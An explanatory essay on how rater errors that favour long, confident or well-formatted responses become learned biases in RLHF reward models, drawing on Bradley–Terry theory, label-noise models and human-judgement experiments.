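# How feature-correlated annotator errors become learned biases in reward models

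## What does a reward model learn from, and what counts as a labelling error?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a single score to a response to a prompt, with higher scores for better responses. Developers of chat assistants use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjusts a language model towards the responses people prefer. The reward model learns from comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Training pushes the chosen response's score above the other's. Some picks are mistakes. A misclick can happen on any pair and favour either response. Other mistakes are correlated with visible features of the responses, such as length, headings or a confident tone. A reward model trained on many of these may score a response higher simply because it is long or sounds confident.

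*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the work that follows a language model's initial training into three parts. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to answer questions. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, aligns it with human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves it on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Preference fine-tuning deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, so a wrong label there is also hard to spot.

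### From a rater's choice to a policy

Lambert gives two responses to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The short one is a single sentence that advises keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. The long one has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a one-line rule and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. If a rater chooses the long one, the dataset gains one record with the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the rater's reason.

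Developers train the reward model on many such records. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. The policy, which is the language model that developers want to improve, then writes responses to further prompts. The reward model scores these responses in place of a rater, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

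Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, familiar from the ranking of sports teams by their match results. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it for a prompt x and responses A and B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x,A)) / [exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))] = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)),

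where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a gap of 1.1 gives 75%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average of

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose many raters judge the same pair of responses and a share p of them picks A. If Δ is the reward for A minus the reward for the other response, the average loss is −p ln σ(Δ) − (1−p) ln σ(−Δ). Its slope is σ(Δ) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = p, which gives Δ = ln(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of picking A. The fitted Δ therefore reproduces the raters' choices, whatever caused them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the reward represents whichever aspects of a response the annotator was using.

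Real preference datasets rarely have many raters per pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of anonymous chatbots. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average, which is enough to estimate a score for each model. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once. Its score can't be estimated from that single result, so the reward model has to predict the score from the features of the text, using raters' choices on other pairs. The score of the long sleep answer therefore depends heavily on how raters judged other answers with headings and lists.

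### Why the size of the reward gap matters

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it could drift a long way from sensible language. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty: maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

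π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π is the optimal policy, π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) cancels in the ratio between two responses to the same prompt, so the optimal policy's odds of writing A over B equal the reference model's odds times exp((r(x,A) − r(x,B))/β). Under Bradley–Terry, that multiplier is (p/(1−p))^(1/β).

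With β = 0.5, a 60% preference for A multiplies the policy's odds by 2.25, a 75% preference by 9, and a 90% preference by 81. Labelling errors that inflate a 60% preference to 75% therefore make the policy's odds four times what they should be, even though the majority still prefers A. A smaller β magnifies the effect.

Only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to every response's reward for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Sun and colleagues point out that a developer who samples several responses and keeps the top-scoring one needs only the correct order, so the size of the differences doesn't matter for that use.

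Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, inverts the same formula and trains the policy on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. Bad labels still affect the result, because the same choices shape a reward that is implicit in the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's.

### Error or taste?

Whether the rater was wrong to choose the long answer about sleep depends on a standard that the dataset does not include. A workable standard is the judgement the same rater would reach with enough time and the relevant expertise. A labelling error is then a recorded choice that differs from that judgement.

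By this standard, the choice may well be right. The long answer contains advice that the short one lacks, such as getting morning light and keeping a fixed wake time, and someone who sleeps badly may want a checklist. Lambert argues that style affects how people take in information, and he presents the long answer as the richer one. If the rater would still choose the lists after an hour's thought, then a reward model that scores lists highly has learned a real preference, and removing it would make the assistant worse.

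If the same long answer, under its tidy headings, recommended a large glass of wine at bedtime, a rater who skimmed both responses and chose it would be making an error, because someone who read carefully and knew something about sleep would have chosen the short one. In both cases the dataset shows a long response chosen over a short one.

Careful people also disagree. If six raters in ten would on reflection choose the checklist and four the single sentence, none of the ten choices is an error, and the correct reward gap is the log-odds of 60%, about 0.41. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, likewise reserve "noise" for uncertainty beyond what the clean labels already have. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model labelling in two stages. A rater first forms a true preference, whose probability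 p is given by the Bradley–Terry model. Something then flips the recorded label with probability ε, so the probability of the observed preference is (1−ε)p + ε(1−p).

Xu and colleagues hold that the flips usually come from outside the rater's decision, for instance from distraction or tampering with the data. That seems too narrow, because under the standard above a label is also wrong when an attentive rater misjudges a technical answer for lack of expertise. The wider definition is harder to apply, since nobody observes the judgement a rater would have reached. A study that counts errors has to substitute something observable, perhaps an expert's verdict or a factual check, and the count will depend on the substitute.

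Many developers now use language models as annotators. It makes less sense to judge a model's label against the label it would have given with more time, so the natural standard is the careful judgement of the people whose preferences the labels are supposed to represent.

### Three kinds of error

The flip rate is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the correct one. The rest of the argument depends on what affects this rate.

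| Kind of error | Flip rate | Example | Term in the label-noise literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same for every pair | A rater hits the wrong button on one pair in twenty | Random classification noise |
| Difficulty-dependent | Varies between pairs, but not with which response is truly better | A rater guesses whenever both responses are highly technical | Purely instance-dependent noise |
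| Directional | Depends on which response is truly better, because the error favours a feature | A rater in a hurry picks the longer response | Instance- and label-dependent noise |

Honest raters would be expected to make difficulty-dependent errors, mislabelling more pairs when the two responses are close in quality. Sun and colleagues assume that a rater identifies the better response more reliably as the gap in true quality grows, and they calculate how often the labels are right for two responses sampled from one model, with normally distributed quality. When the squared product of the rater's acuity and the spread in quality is 1, about 67.5% of the labels are right; when it is 10, about 84% are. If a label counts as wrong whenever it favours the response with the lower true reward, the Bradley–Terry model also describes a rater who makes difficulty-dependent errors. Training relies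 on these errors, because their frequency is the only evidence of how large the gap in reward is.

Researchers also simulate this kind of error. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, and flips them more often when the two strengths are close. The paper calls this more realistic than uniform noise.

The label-noise literature makes the distinctions exact with two functions. Let "A is better" and "B is better" be the two possible true labels. Write ρ₊(x) for the flip rate on pair x when A is better, and ρ₋(x) for the flip rate when B is better. (Here x stands for the whole item that the rater sees, prompt and both responses.) If careful judges would prefer A with probability η(x), then the probability that the dataset records A as the winner is, as Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance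 and Label Dependent Label Noise*, state it,

(1 − ρ₊(x)) · η(x) + ρ₋(x) · (1 − η(x)).

Under random classification noise, the error rates for truly positive and truly negative examples, ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x), equal the same constant. Under class-conditional noise, both rates are constant but can differ from each other. Under purely instance-dependent noise, the rates can vary with x, but ρ₊(x) must equal ρ₋(x). Under instance- and label-dependent noise, the rates can vary with both x and the true label, provided they sum to less than one so that the observed labels still carry some information about the true ones.

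An error in favour of length belongs to the last class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is the longer response and a hurried rater rejects it 5% of the time when it is better (ρ₊) but picks it 30% of the time when it is worse (ρ₋). The two rates differ on the same pair, so the noise is not purely instance-dependent. Class-conditional noise would have the same ρ₊ and ρ₋ for every pair, but here the two rates swap when B is the longer response. At these rates, if careful judges would split evenly on a pair, hurried raters would pick the longer response 62.5% of the time.

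Class-conditional noise has a fairly harmless counterpart in preference data. If response A is always on the left of the screen, this noise describes a rater who tends to click on one side. Shuffling the positions spreads that tendency evenly over better and worse responses, leaving uniform error. Shuffling doesn't remove errors that depend on length, because moving a response doesn't change its length.

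The distinction between difficulty and direction is unclear if every pair has exactly one right answer, because which response is better is then a fact about the pair, and any flip rate could count as a function of the pair alone. The distinction is still meaningful for pairs that look alike to the rater, with the same lengths and apparent difficulty, but differ in which response is better. It is also meaningful where careful judges would disagree with each other.

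Authors use these terms inconsistently, which matters when a paper claims to handle "instance-dependent" noise. Xu and colleagues use the phrase for a flip rate that they predict partly from the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths. Swapping the responses changes neither number, so their model can represent difficulty-dependent errors, with long pairs noisier than short ones, but not a tendency for the longer response to win. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) applies the same phrase to noise that also depends on the true label, which would include directional error. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) sorts noise models into completely at random, at random, and not at random, and notes that this division has no universally accepted definition.

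Directional error also violates an assumption used in training the reward model. Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions under which human choices would follow Bradley–Terry. Each rater compares the two responses by their true reward plus a personal bias, and the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution, centred on zero, for every pair. Many kinds of individual quirk meet these conditions, but a preference for longer responses that most raters share does not, because it shifts the centre of the distribution according to the difference in length.

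In the causal account examined here, raters judging difficult pairs rely on a visible feature, such as length, so their errors lean in the same direction across the whole dataset. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this bias more precise instead of averaging it out, and the labels alone don't show whether raters made mistakes or actually preferred the feature. The reward model therefore fits the bias as though it were quality, and a policy trained on that reward produces more of the feature than benefits users. Any of these links could be weaker than the account requires, and the reward model might have learned its bonus for length from something other than raters' mistakes.

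## Why do raters make predictable errors on pairs that are hard to judge?

Raters who misjudge hard pairs err more often in one direction than the other. One explanation is attribute substitution, which Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed in *Representativeness Revisited* as a general account of intuitive judgement. When a person has to judge something that is hard to assess (the target attribute), they instead judge a related property that comes to mind more easily (the heuristic attribute). They report the result as an answer to the original question and don't correct it.

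In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gives the example of someone who has to estimate what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year. That person may instead judge whether quick break-ups come easily to mind.

A well-known test used a sketch of Tom W., a fictitious graduate student with a need for order and a dull writing style. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, and they gave the second group reasons to distrust it. A careful ranking by likelihood would have generally placed larger fields higher, even though Tom resembled their students less. But the two groups' average rankings had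 a correlation of 0.97.

Kahneman argues that people in this position understand the question perfectly well and simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one. The easy answer comes with high confidence, so they see little reason to check it. Checking is often lax even when it would take seconds. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Half of 93 Princeton students got the price of the ball wrong. (It is five cents.)

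Expertise does not reliably help. Kahneman and Frederick recall a 1969 survey of 84 participants at meetings of mathematical psychologists, including some who had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much confidence in small samples, although most of them could have found the right answers with a quick calculation.

### From an easy impression to a wrong label

Suppose a user asks how a small website should store its users' passwords. One response recommends Argon2, an algorithm designed to be slow to compute, in three sentences. The other recommends plain SHA-256, a general-purpose algorithm, with headings, a code sample and a comparison table. The short response is better because SHA-256 is so fast that an attacker with a stolen copy of the database can test enormous numbers of guesses.

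The target attribute is how well each response's advice would protect the passwords. To judge that, the rater has to know why speed is a flaw here, or look it up. The rater can see length and layout without effort, and Kahneman lists size among the properties that people register automatically. The rater therefore has an impression of which response looks more thorough before finishing either. That impression is relevant, because thorough answers are often better. If nothing in the text seems wrong, the rater picks the longer response.

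Time pressure makes a correction less likely. Kahneman cites research in which deliberate checking got worse when people were hurried or had a second task. Paid annotation can be quick work. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of responses, and median pay across their experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, £0.30 pays for less than a minute and a half, in which the rater has to read two responses and a prompt that sometimes contains a whole news article.

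If the long response had recommended Argon2 and the short one SHA-256, the same habit would have produced the correct label. Substitution therefore creates errors in a consistent direction.

A pair can be hard to judge because the responses are so close in quality that even an expert hesitates, or because they are far apart in a way the rater can't see, like the two answers about passwords. Attribute substitution applies whenever the target attribute is hard to assess, which includes pairs with a large but hidden difference. If accuracy depended only on the gap in quality, as in the model Sun and colleagues use, the password pair would be easy. Mistakes on such pairs also do more harm than mistakes on near ties, where the chosen response is only slightly worse.

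### More errors, or errors in one direction?

Showing that raters make more errors on hard pairs takes different evidence from showing that their errors tend to favor one kind of response. Raters may have this bias on easy pairs too, for example if they give a little extra credit for length on every pair.

The evidence that errors become more frequent as pairs get harder to judge is mostly indirect. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark whether responses contained various types of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.94 on whether a response refused the request and 0.64 on whether it was factually wrong. They attributed the difference to effort and subjectivity, because anyone can spot a refusal but checking facts takes work. When raters disagree about a fact, some of them must be wrong, so the lower agreement suggests more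 errors on the harder judgement. It doesn't show how errors change as two responses get closer in quality. A direct test would count wrong choices on pairs with known quality gaps, from wide to narrow, but none of the experiments described below does this.

The claim that raters err in a consistent direction has much better support, because an experimenter can change a visible feature of a response, keep the substance the same, and see whether raters' judgements change.

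### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of model responses with instructions that the raters didn't see. One told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. A third asked for complex language and a fourth for simple language. Five models wrote a total of 1,500 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each response was. The instructions might have changed how many errors the responses actually contained, so the researchers annotated 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

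The table gives the percentage of responses marked as containing each error, first by crowdworkers and then by the authors. It leaves out responses that refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors | Inconsistent with the prompt | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3 / 20.3 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 3.2 / 5.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1 / 12.5 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 / 24.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 1.2 / 10.5 |
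| Simple language | 5.1 / 25.0 | 4.1 / 16.7 | 0.3 / 1.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 / 18.6 | 2.4 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 15.2 |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the authors in every condition, but the gap depended on tone. They reported errors at a little over half the authors' rate for cautious responses and about one eleventh of it for authoritative ones. When the wording changed from cautious to authoritative, the crowdworkers' rate fell while the authors' rate roughly doubled.

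This evidence is somewhat weakened by the fact that the authors knew what they were testing, and they say that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. The sample is also small. With 300 examples spread over five conditions, each has about 60, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three responses. The contrast between cautious and authoritative responses is clearer than either comparison with the baseline. It also agrees with the finding that crowdworkers marked fewer errors in responses that other raters had found more assertive, whatever instruction the model had received.

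Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex responses, and their rate fell further short of the researchers' own for the simple ones, contrary to what Hosking and colleagues had expected. Complexity did seem to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of complex responses and the crowdworkers in only 3.2%. So an impressive-looking feature doesn't necessarily mislead raters about every kind of error.

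An earlier experiment in the same paper gives some idea of what raters weigh in a single score. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 outputs for overall quality, and another group marked the errors in them. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the prompt lowered it much less. We would expect this if raters judge by what they can easily see, but some may just dislike refusals more than factual errors.

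Some pairs also included a planted response that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their answers to the specific questions.

### Length with nothing added

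The cleanest evidence on length comes from outside AI, in a study of peer review. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers took ten reviews of submitted papers and padded them without adding anything useful, by repeating the summary in other sections, writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions, and copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 evaluators, who had reviewed or overseen reviews of other papers at the conference, was then randomly given the short or long version of one review and scored its quality from 1 to 7.

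The short versions averaged 3.73 and the long ones 4.29. When one evaluator's score for the long version of a review is compared with another's score for the short version, the long version scored higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 64% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.58, which here is due entirely to filler.

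The evaluators also rated four specific qualities on five-point scales. Padding raised the rating for coverage, meaning whether the review dealt with everything it should, by 0.83 points, and the other three ratings by 0.25 to 0.37. The padding covered nothing new, so the evaluators seem to have judged coverage by length. Senior evaluators were not clearly less affected. Padding raised the overall score by 0.39 points among meta-reviewers, who oversee other reviewers, and by 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but the confidence intervals overlap.

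Goldberg and colleagues list several limitations. The evaluators were volunteers, they knew their scores were for research, and the scores had no consequences. The evaluators also had not reviewed the papers themselves, so they knew them less well than the original reviewers did.

The study also differs from reward modelling in that each evaluator saw only one version, while a preference rater sees two responses side by side. This difference can greatly affect judgments. Kahneman describes a study in which people priced sets of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 sound pieces, and the larger had the same 24 plus 16 more, nine of them broken. People who saw only one set offered $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both were consistently willing to pay more for the larger set, since it contained everything in the smaller one.

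A rater who saw a padded review next to its original might likewise notice that the extra text was filler, but paired responses in a preference dataset are rarely that similar. The two answers about passwords share almost no sentences, so comparing them side by side doesn't expose the padding and makes the difference in length more obvious. It's therefore hard to say whether side-by-side comparison would shrink the effect or increase it.

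*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length of a language model's explanation affects people's trust in its answer. Participants read a question, the model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Many of the questions came from a benchmark on which people without specialist training do little better than chance, so participants had to rely on the explanation. In the relevant experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, each worded to express low, medium or high confidence.

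Longer explanations made participants more confident in the model's answers. The extra length could not have made those answers more accurate, because the model chose each answer before writing its explanation. The study measured confidence in one answer at a time, so we can only infer that length has a similar effect when raters choose between two.

### Citations, and the reasons raters give

A list of references may work in a similar way. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses users' preferences between answers from language models that search the web. Users favour answers with more citations; the coefficient is 0.209 and statistically significant. Citing Wikipedia, however, has a small negative coefficient, −0.071. These are correlations in ordinary use. Models that take in more search results also cite more sources, and their answers might be better because of the extra results.

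In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators scored and commented on four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds, and two analysts studied the scores and comments. One evaluator marked down an answer that the analysts considered complete because "the data is not fully justified as the response is too brief". In the second round, long answers raised the evaluators' satisfaction and long lists of references raised their trust, even when the sources were poor or the links failed. The evaluators also mixed up the criteria, for instance by rating correctness according to how much detail an answer gave.

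Some of the last prompts asked about things that do not exist, such as the changes introduced by a UNESCO charter on AI education. One chatbot said there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected, although their task in that round was to report errors.

All the evaluators and analysts belonged to the research team, and nobody controlled the length of the answers, so the study can't show that length caused the higher scores. The evaluators were also inconsistent, and sometimes gave poor marks to answers with credible sources. But in their comments, experienced academics gave length and the number of references as reasons for their scores, which the controlled experiments could not reveal. Such comments probably understate the problem, because people who don't notice that they have substituted one question for another won't report it.

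### Why a constant lean matters most on close pairs

Goldberg and colleagues' results can also be used to estimate how a bias affects judgments of easy and hard pairs. In a separate analysis of evaluations outside the trial, they model each score as the sum of the review's quality, the evaluator's general leniency, and a remainder specific to that evaluation. The remainder has a standard deviation of about 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 points for review quality. When one evaluator compares two reviews, leniency cancels out, and the difference between the two remainders has a standard deviation of about 1.31 points.

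Suppose the remainders follow a normal distribution and one of the two reviews gets the 0.56-point bonus that padding earned in the trial. The chance that the padded review wins is then:

| True quality of the padded review | Wins without the bonus | Wins with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 points worse | 35% | 52% |
| 1 point worse | 22% | 37% |
| 2 points worse | 6% | 14% |

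As a rough check, the same model predicts that two different evaluators would favour the padded version of one review 65% of the time, close to the 64% in the trial.

The bonus is the same in every row, but it changes about 17 choices in 100 when the reviews are equally good and about 7 in 100 when the padded one is two points worse. So a small, steady preference for length is enough to make most of the damage occur on hard pairs, even if raters don't rely on length more when judging them.

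Attribute substitution makes the stronger prediction that raters' bias toward surface cues itself grows as the target attribute becomes harder to judge. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, but they also changed the prompts and evaluation forms between rounds. A proper test would vary difficulty and length independently and look for an interaction.

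### Could something else explain the results?

Inattention could also cause errors, but random clicking wouldn't push them in one direction. Hosking and colleagues also found that raters scored the planted off-topic response below its partner more than 97% of the time, so very few were clicking at random. Skimming is harder to rule out, because a rater can spot an off-topic response at a glance. But a rater who skims two answers and picks the longer one is still answering an easy question in place of a hard one. Whether raters skim or lack knowledge matters mainly for the remedy, because more time would help someone who is skimming but would do little for someone who has never heard of Argon2 and doesn't look it up.

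Raters may instead really like long and confident answers. This is a serious possibility for overall preferences. A user who picks the answer with more citations may want to follow them up later, and neither *Search Arena*'s coefficient nor the comments that Oliveira and colleagues collected can rule that out. The better experiments avoid the problem by asking questions that have right answers, such as whether a response contains a factual error or how likely a trivia answer is to be correct. Goldberg and colleagues' trial falls in between. A few readers might prefer a review that restates the abstract, but it is hard to see how taste could explain the higher marks for coverage.

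One objection is that raters are right to use length because it is a fair sign of quality. Goldberg and colleagues mention earlier research in which journal articles that received longer reviews went on to collect more citations, which may mean that longer reviews tend to be better. A hurried rater who favours length could then be right more often than one who ignores it. Kahneman makes a similar point about judging the distance of mountains. Blur is a good cue because distant mountains look hazier, but people who rely on it overestimate distances on foggy days. They usually fail to allow for the fog, even though they know it's there.

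This explains the habit but doesn't make the resulting labels correct, because padding makes a review longer without adding content. The objection does limit the findings, though. The experiments show that raters give credit for length even when the extra text adds nothing, but not that they give too much credit for length across ordinary pairs, where longer answers often do contain more. Measuring that takes evidence from real preference datasets.

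### When the judge is a language model

Goldberg and colleagues cite four earlier papers which found that AI judges (language models used as annotators) strongly favour longer responses, and warn that training on these judgements can make a model's own responses longer. Human and AI judges therefore seem to share this bias, though not necessarily for the same reason. Attribute substitution is a theory about people, who get tired and hurry. An AI judge might have picked up its preference from human ratings used in its training, or from something else.

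AI judges also differ from people in how their errors are distributed across raters. In Goldberg and colleagues' model, human evaluators from outside a paper's review process differ in general leniency, with a variance 0.44 times that of review quality. People probably also vary in how much length sways them. If each rater adds a personal bonus for length, large for some, small for others and negative for a few, the overall bias in a dataset labelled by several hundred people will be close to the average bonus. The bias that most raters share remains, but one person's unusual preference for bullet points affects only that person's labels.

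When a single AI judge labels every pair, no other rater's errors offset its own. If it treats a comparison table as a sign of rigour, it can do so on every pair that contains one, and the labels will look consistent. Running the same judge twice mostly produces the same labels, so agreement between the runs is poor evidence that a label is right. Adding judges built on other models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and models trained on similar data may well share some errors.

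On the other hand, an AI judge's bias is much easier to measure. A developer can show the judge a pair of responses, pad one of them, and submit the pair again in a new session, where the judge has no record of the first. Repeating this over thousands of pairs gives a direct estimate of how much padding shifts that judge's preferences. To test people, Goldberg and colleagues had to recruit 458 evaluators and show each of them only one version, because anyone who had read both would have known what was being added.

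## Why do these errors not average out in a larger dataset?

Averaging removes errors only if they go in opposite directions about equally often. When annotators are biased towards length, their errors always favour the longer response. Shuffling the pairs makes these errors help response A as often as response B, but it doesn't cancel them, because the reward model processes both responses and can detect which one is longer. A larger dataset contains more pairs with the same bias.

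What the reward model learns follows from the flip rates. The dataset records A as the winner if A is better and the label survives, or if B is better and the label flips, so the probability q of a recorded win for A is

q = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η).

Here η = σ(Δ) is the preference of careful judges when the true reward gap is Δ. With unlimited data, a reward model that can fit every pair learns the log-odds of q instead of Δ. The numbers below compare this learned gap with the true one.

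### Uniform errors shrink the gap

If both flip rates equal the same constant ε, the formula simplifies to

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½).

As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the recorded preference q falls on the same side of 50% as the true preference η, so the better response still wins most of its recorded comparisons, but by a smaller margin. At a flip rate of 20%, a true reward gap of 1 (a 73.1% preference) becomes a recorded preference of 63.9%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.57. With β = 0.5, the policy then multiplies its odds of writing the better response by 3.1 instead of 7.4.

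A developer could compensate for much of this shrinkage by lowering β, but not all of it, because large gaps shrink more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, no response can win more than 80% of the time, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39, and a true gap of 3 is learned as 1.22.

Flip rates in real datasets might be much higher than 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates rates of 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, all public datasets of human preferences. If the errors in SHP were uniform at that rate, a true gap of 1 would shrink to 0.04. These figures are the share of labels flagged as noisy, and on subjective questions some of those labels may reflect a minority taste. They also don't separate uniform errors from feature-correlated ones, a distinction that matters more than the rate.

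### Difficulty-dependent errors change how much each pair counts

Suppose the flip rate varies between pairs but doesn't depend on which response is better. For example, raters might mislabel 5% of pairs of short answers and 40% of pairs of long ones. A true reward gap of 1 then becomes 0.89 between two short answers and 0.19 between two long ones. The better answer still gets the higher reward in both cases, but quality differences among long answers count for about a fifth as much as among short ones. A policy trained on this reward therefore gains much less from improving a long answer than from improving a short one.

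Menon and colleagues prove that if the flip rate depends only on the item, here the pair, and is below one half for every item, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on noisy labels also makes the fewest on clean labels. Any method that approaches the best performance on noisy labels with more data therefore approaches the best performance on clean labels too. Noise slows this down, because the excess error on clean labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times the excess error on noisy ones, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate on any item. If ρ_max is 40%, that factor is 5.

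Errors can greatly increase the number of labels needed. Suppose a developer wants the better answer's share of wins to be two standard errors above 50%. With a true gap of 1 and no errors, this takes about 15 votes on the pair. With 40% of the votes flipped, it takes about 460.

Menon and colleagues also tested mistakes that cluster on hard cases. They flipped labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, more often for the digits that were easier to confuse. With 30% of the training labels flipped, a simple linear model still classified 94% of the test images correctly, but with 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%.

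The theorem guarantees that the winner of each pair stays the same, but not that pairs keep their ranking by how one-sided they are. In the example above, a true gap of 0.5 between two short answers shrinks to 0.45, which is still more than twice what remains of a true gap of 1 between two long answers. To preserve that ranking as well, Menon and colleagues require the flip rate to be highest where careful judges are evenly split and to fall as their preference gets stronger. (If the two flip rates differ, ρ₊ − ρ₋ must also never rise as η rises.) A flip rate that depends on length doesn't meet this condition.

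The proof also assumes a model that can fit every item separately, and Menon and colleagues note that the result can fail for a more restricted model. A reward model is restricted in this way because it has to give each response one score for all its comparisons.

Suppose a long technical answer A has a true Bradley–Terry score 0.2 higher than B's and 1.2 higher than C's. Raters mislabel 40% of the comparisons that involve A and 5% of those between B and C. A still wins 51% of the time against B and 55% against C. But B beats C 71% of the time, and if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A by about 0.18. So even if raters are equally likely to make an error whichever answer is better, a good answer can rank below a slightly worse one that is easier to judge.

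In milder cases, though, the common expectation that models can learn despite noisy labels is reasonable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work by Im and Li that found moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data are well structured.

### Directional errors move the point where the majority changes

Consider a rater who picks the longer response with probability s, without weighing anything else, and otherwise labels correctly. Let A be the longer response. This rater never rejects A by mistake, so ρ₊ = 0, and wrongly picks A with probability s when B is better, so ρ₋ = s. The formula gives

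q = s + (1 − s)η.

If s = 0.2 and the two responses are equally good, annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model therefore learns to score the longer response 0.41 higher, even though the two should score the same.

The recorded majority favours the longer response whenever q is above one half. Solving for η gives η > (1 − 2s)/(2 − 2s), which in terms of odds is η/(1 − η) > 1 − 2s. Under Bradley–Terry those odds equal e^Δ, where Δ is the true reward of the longer response minus that of the shorter. The longer response therefore wins the majority if Δ > ln(1 − 2s), or in other words

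unless it is worse by more than −ln(1 − 2s).

At s = 0.2 this threshold is 0.51. It is above zero for any positive s, so however rarely raters fall back on length, the majority can choose the wrong response when a pair is close enough to a tie. The table shows the effect at s = 0.2 for several true gaps.

| True gap, longer minus shorter | Longer wins, careful judges | Longer wins, recorded | Learned gap |
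|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 30% | −0.87 |
| −1 | 27% | 42% | −0.34 |
| −0.5 | 38% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 73% | 78% | 1.29 |
| 2 | 88% | 90% | 2.25 |

The bonus for length is 0.25 when the longer response is much better and 1.13 when it is much worse, because a rater who looks only at length is usually right in the first case and usually wrong in the second.

This rater gets fewer labels wrong than the uniform one. If the longer response is better half the time, a rater who blindly picks it on 20% of pairs mislabels about 10% of all pairs. Uniform errors at a rate of 20% produce twice as many wrong labels but don't reverse any majority.

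The number of majorities that change depends on how many pairs are close in quality. In the setting where Sun and colleagues calculated that 67.5% of labels would be right, the longer response is worse by less than 0.51 in about 14% of pairs, if length is unrelated to quality. Raters with s = 0.2 would reverse the majority on all of these pairs. In their setting with 84% of labels right, about 4.5% of pairs would be reversed.

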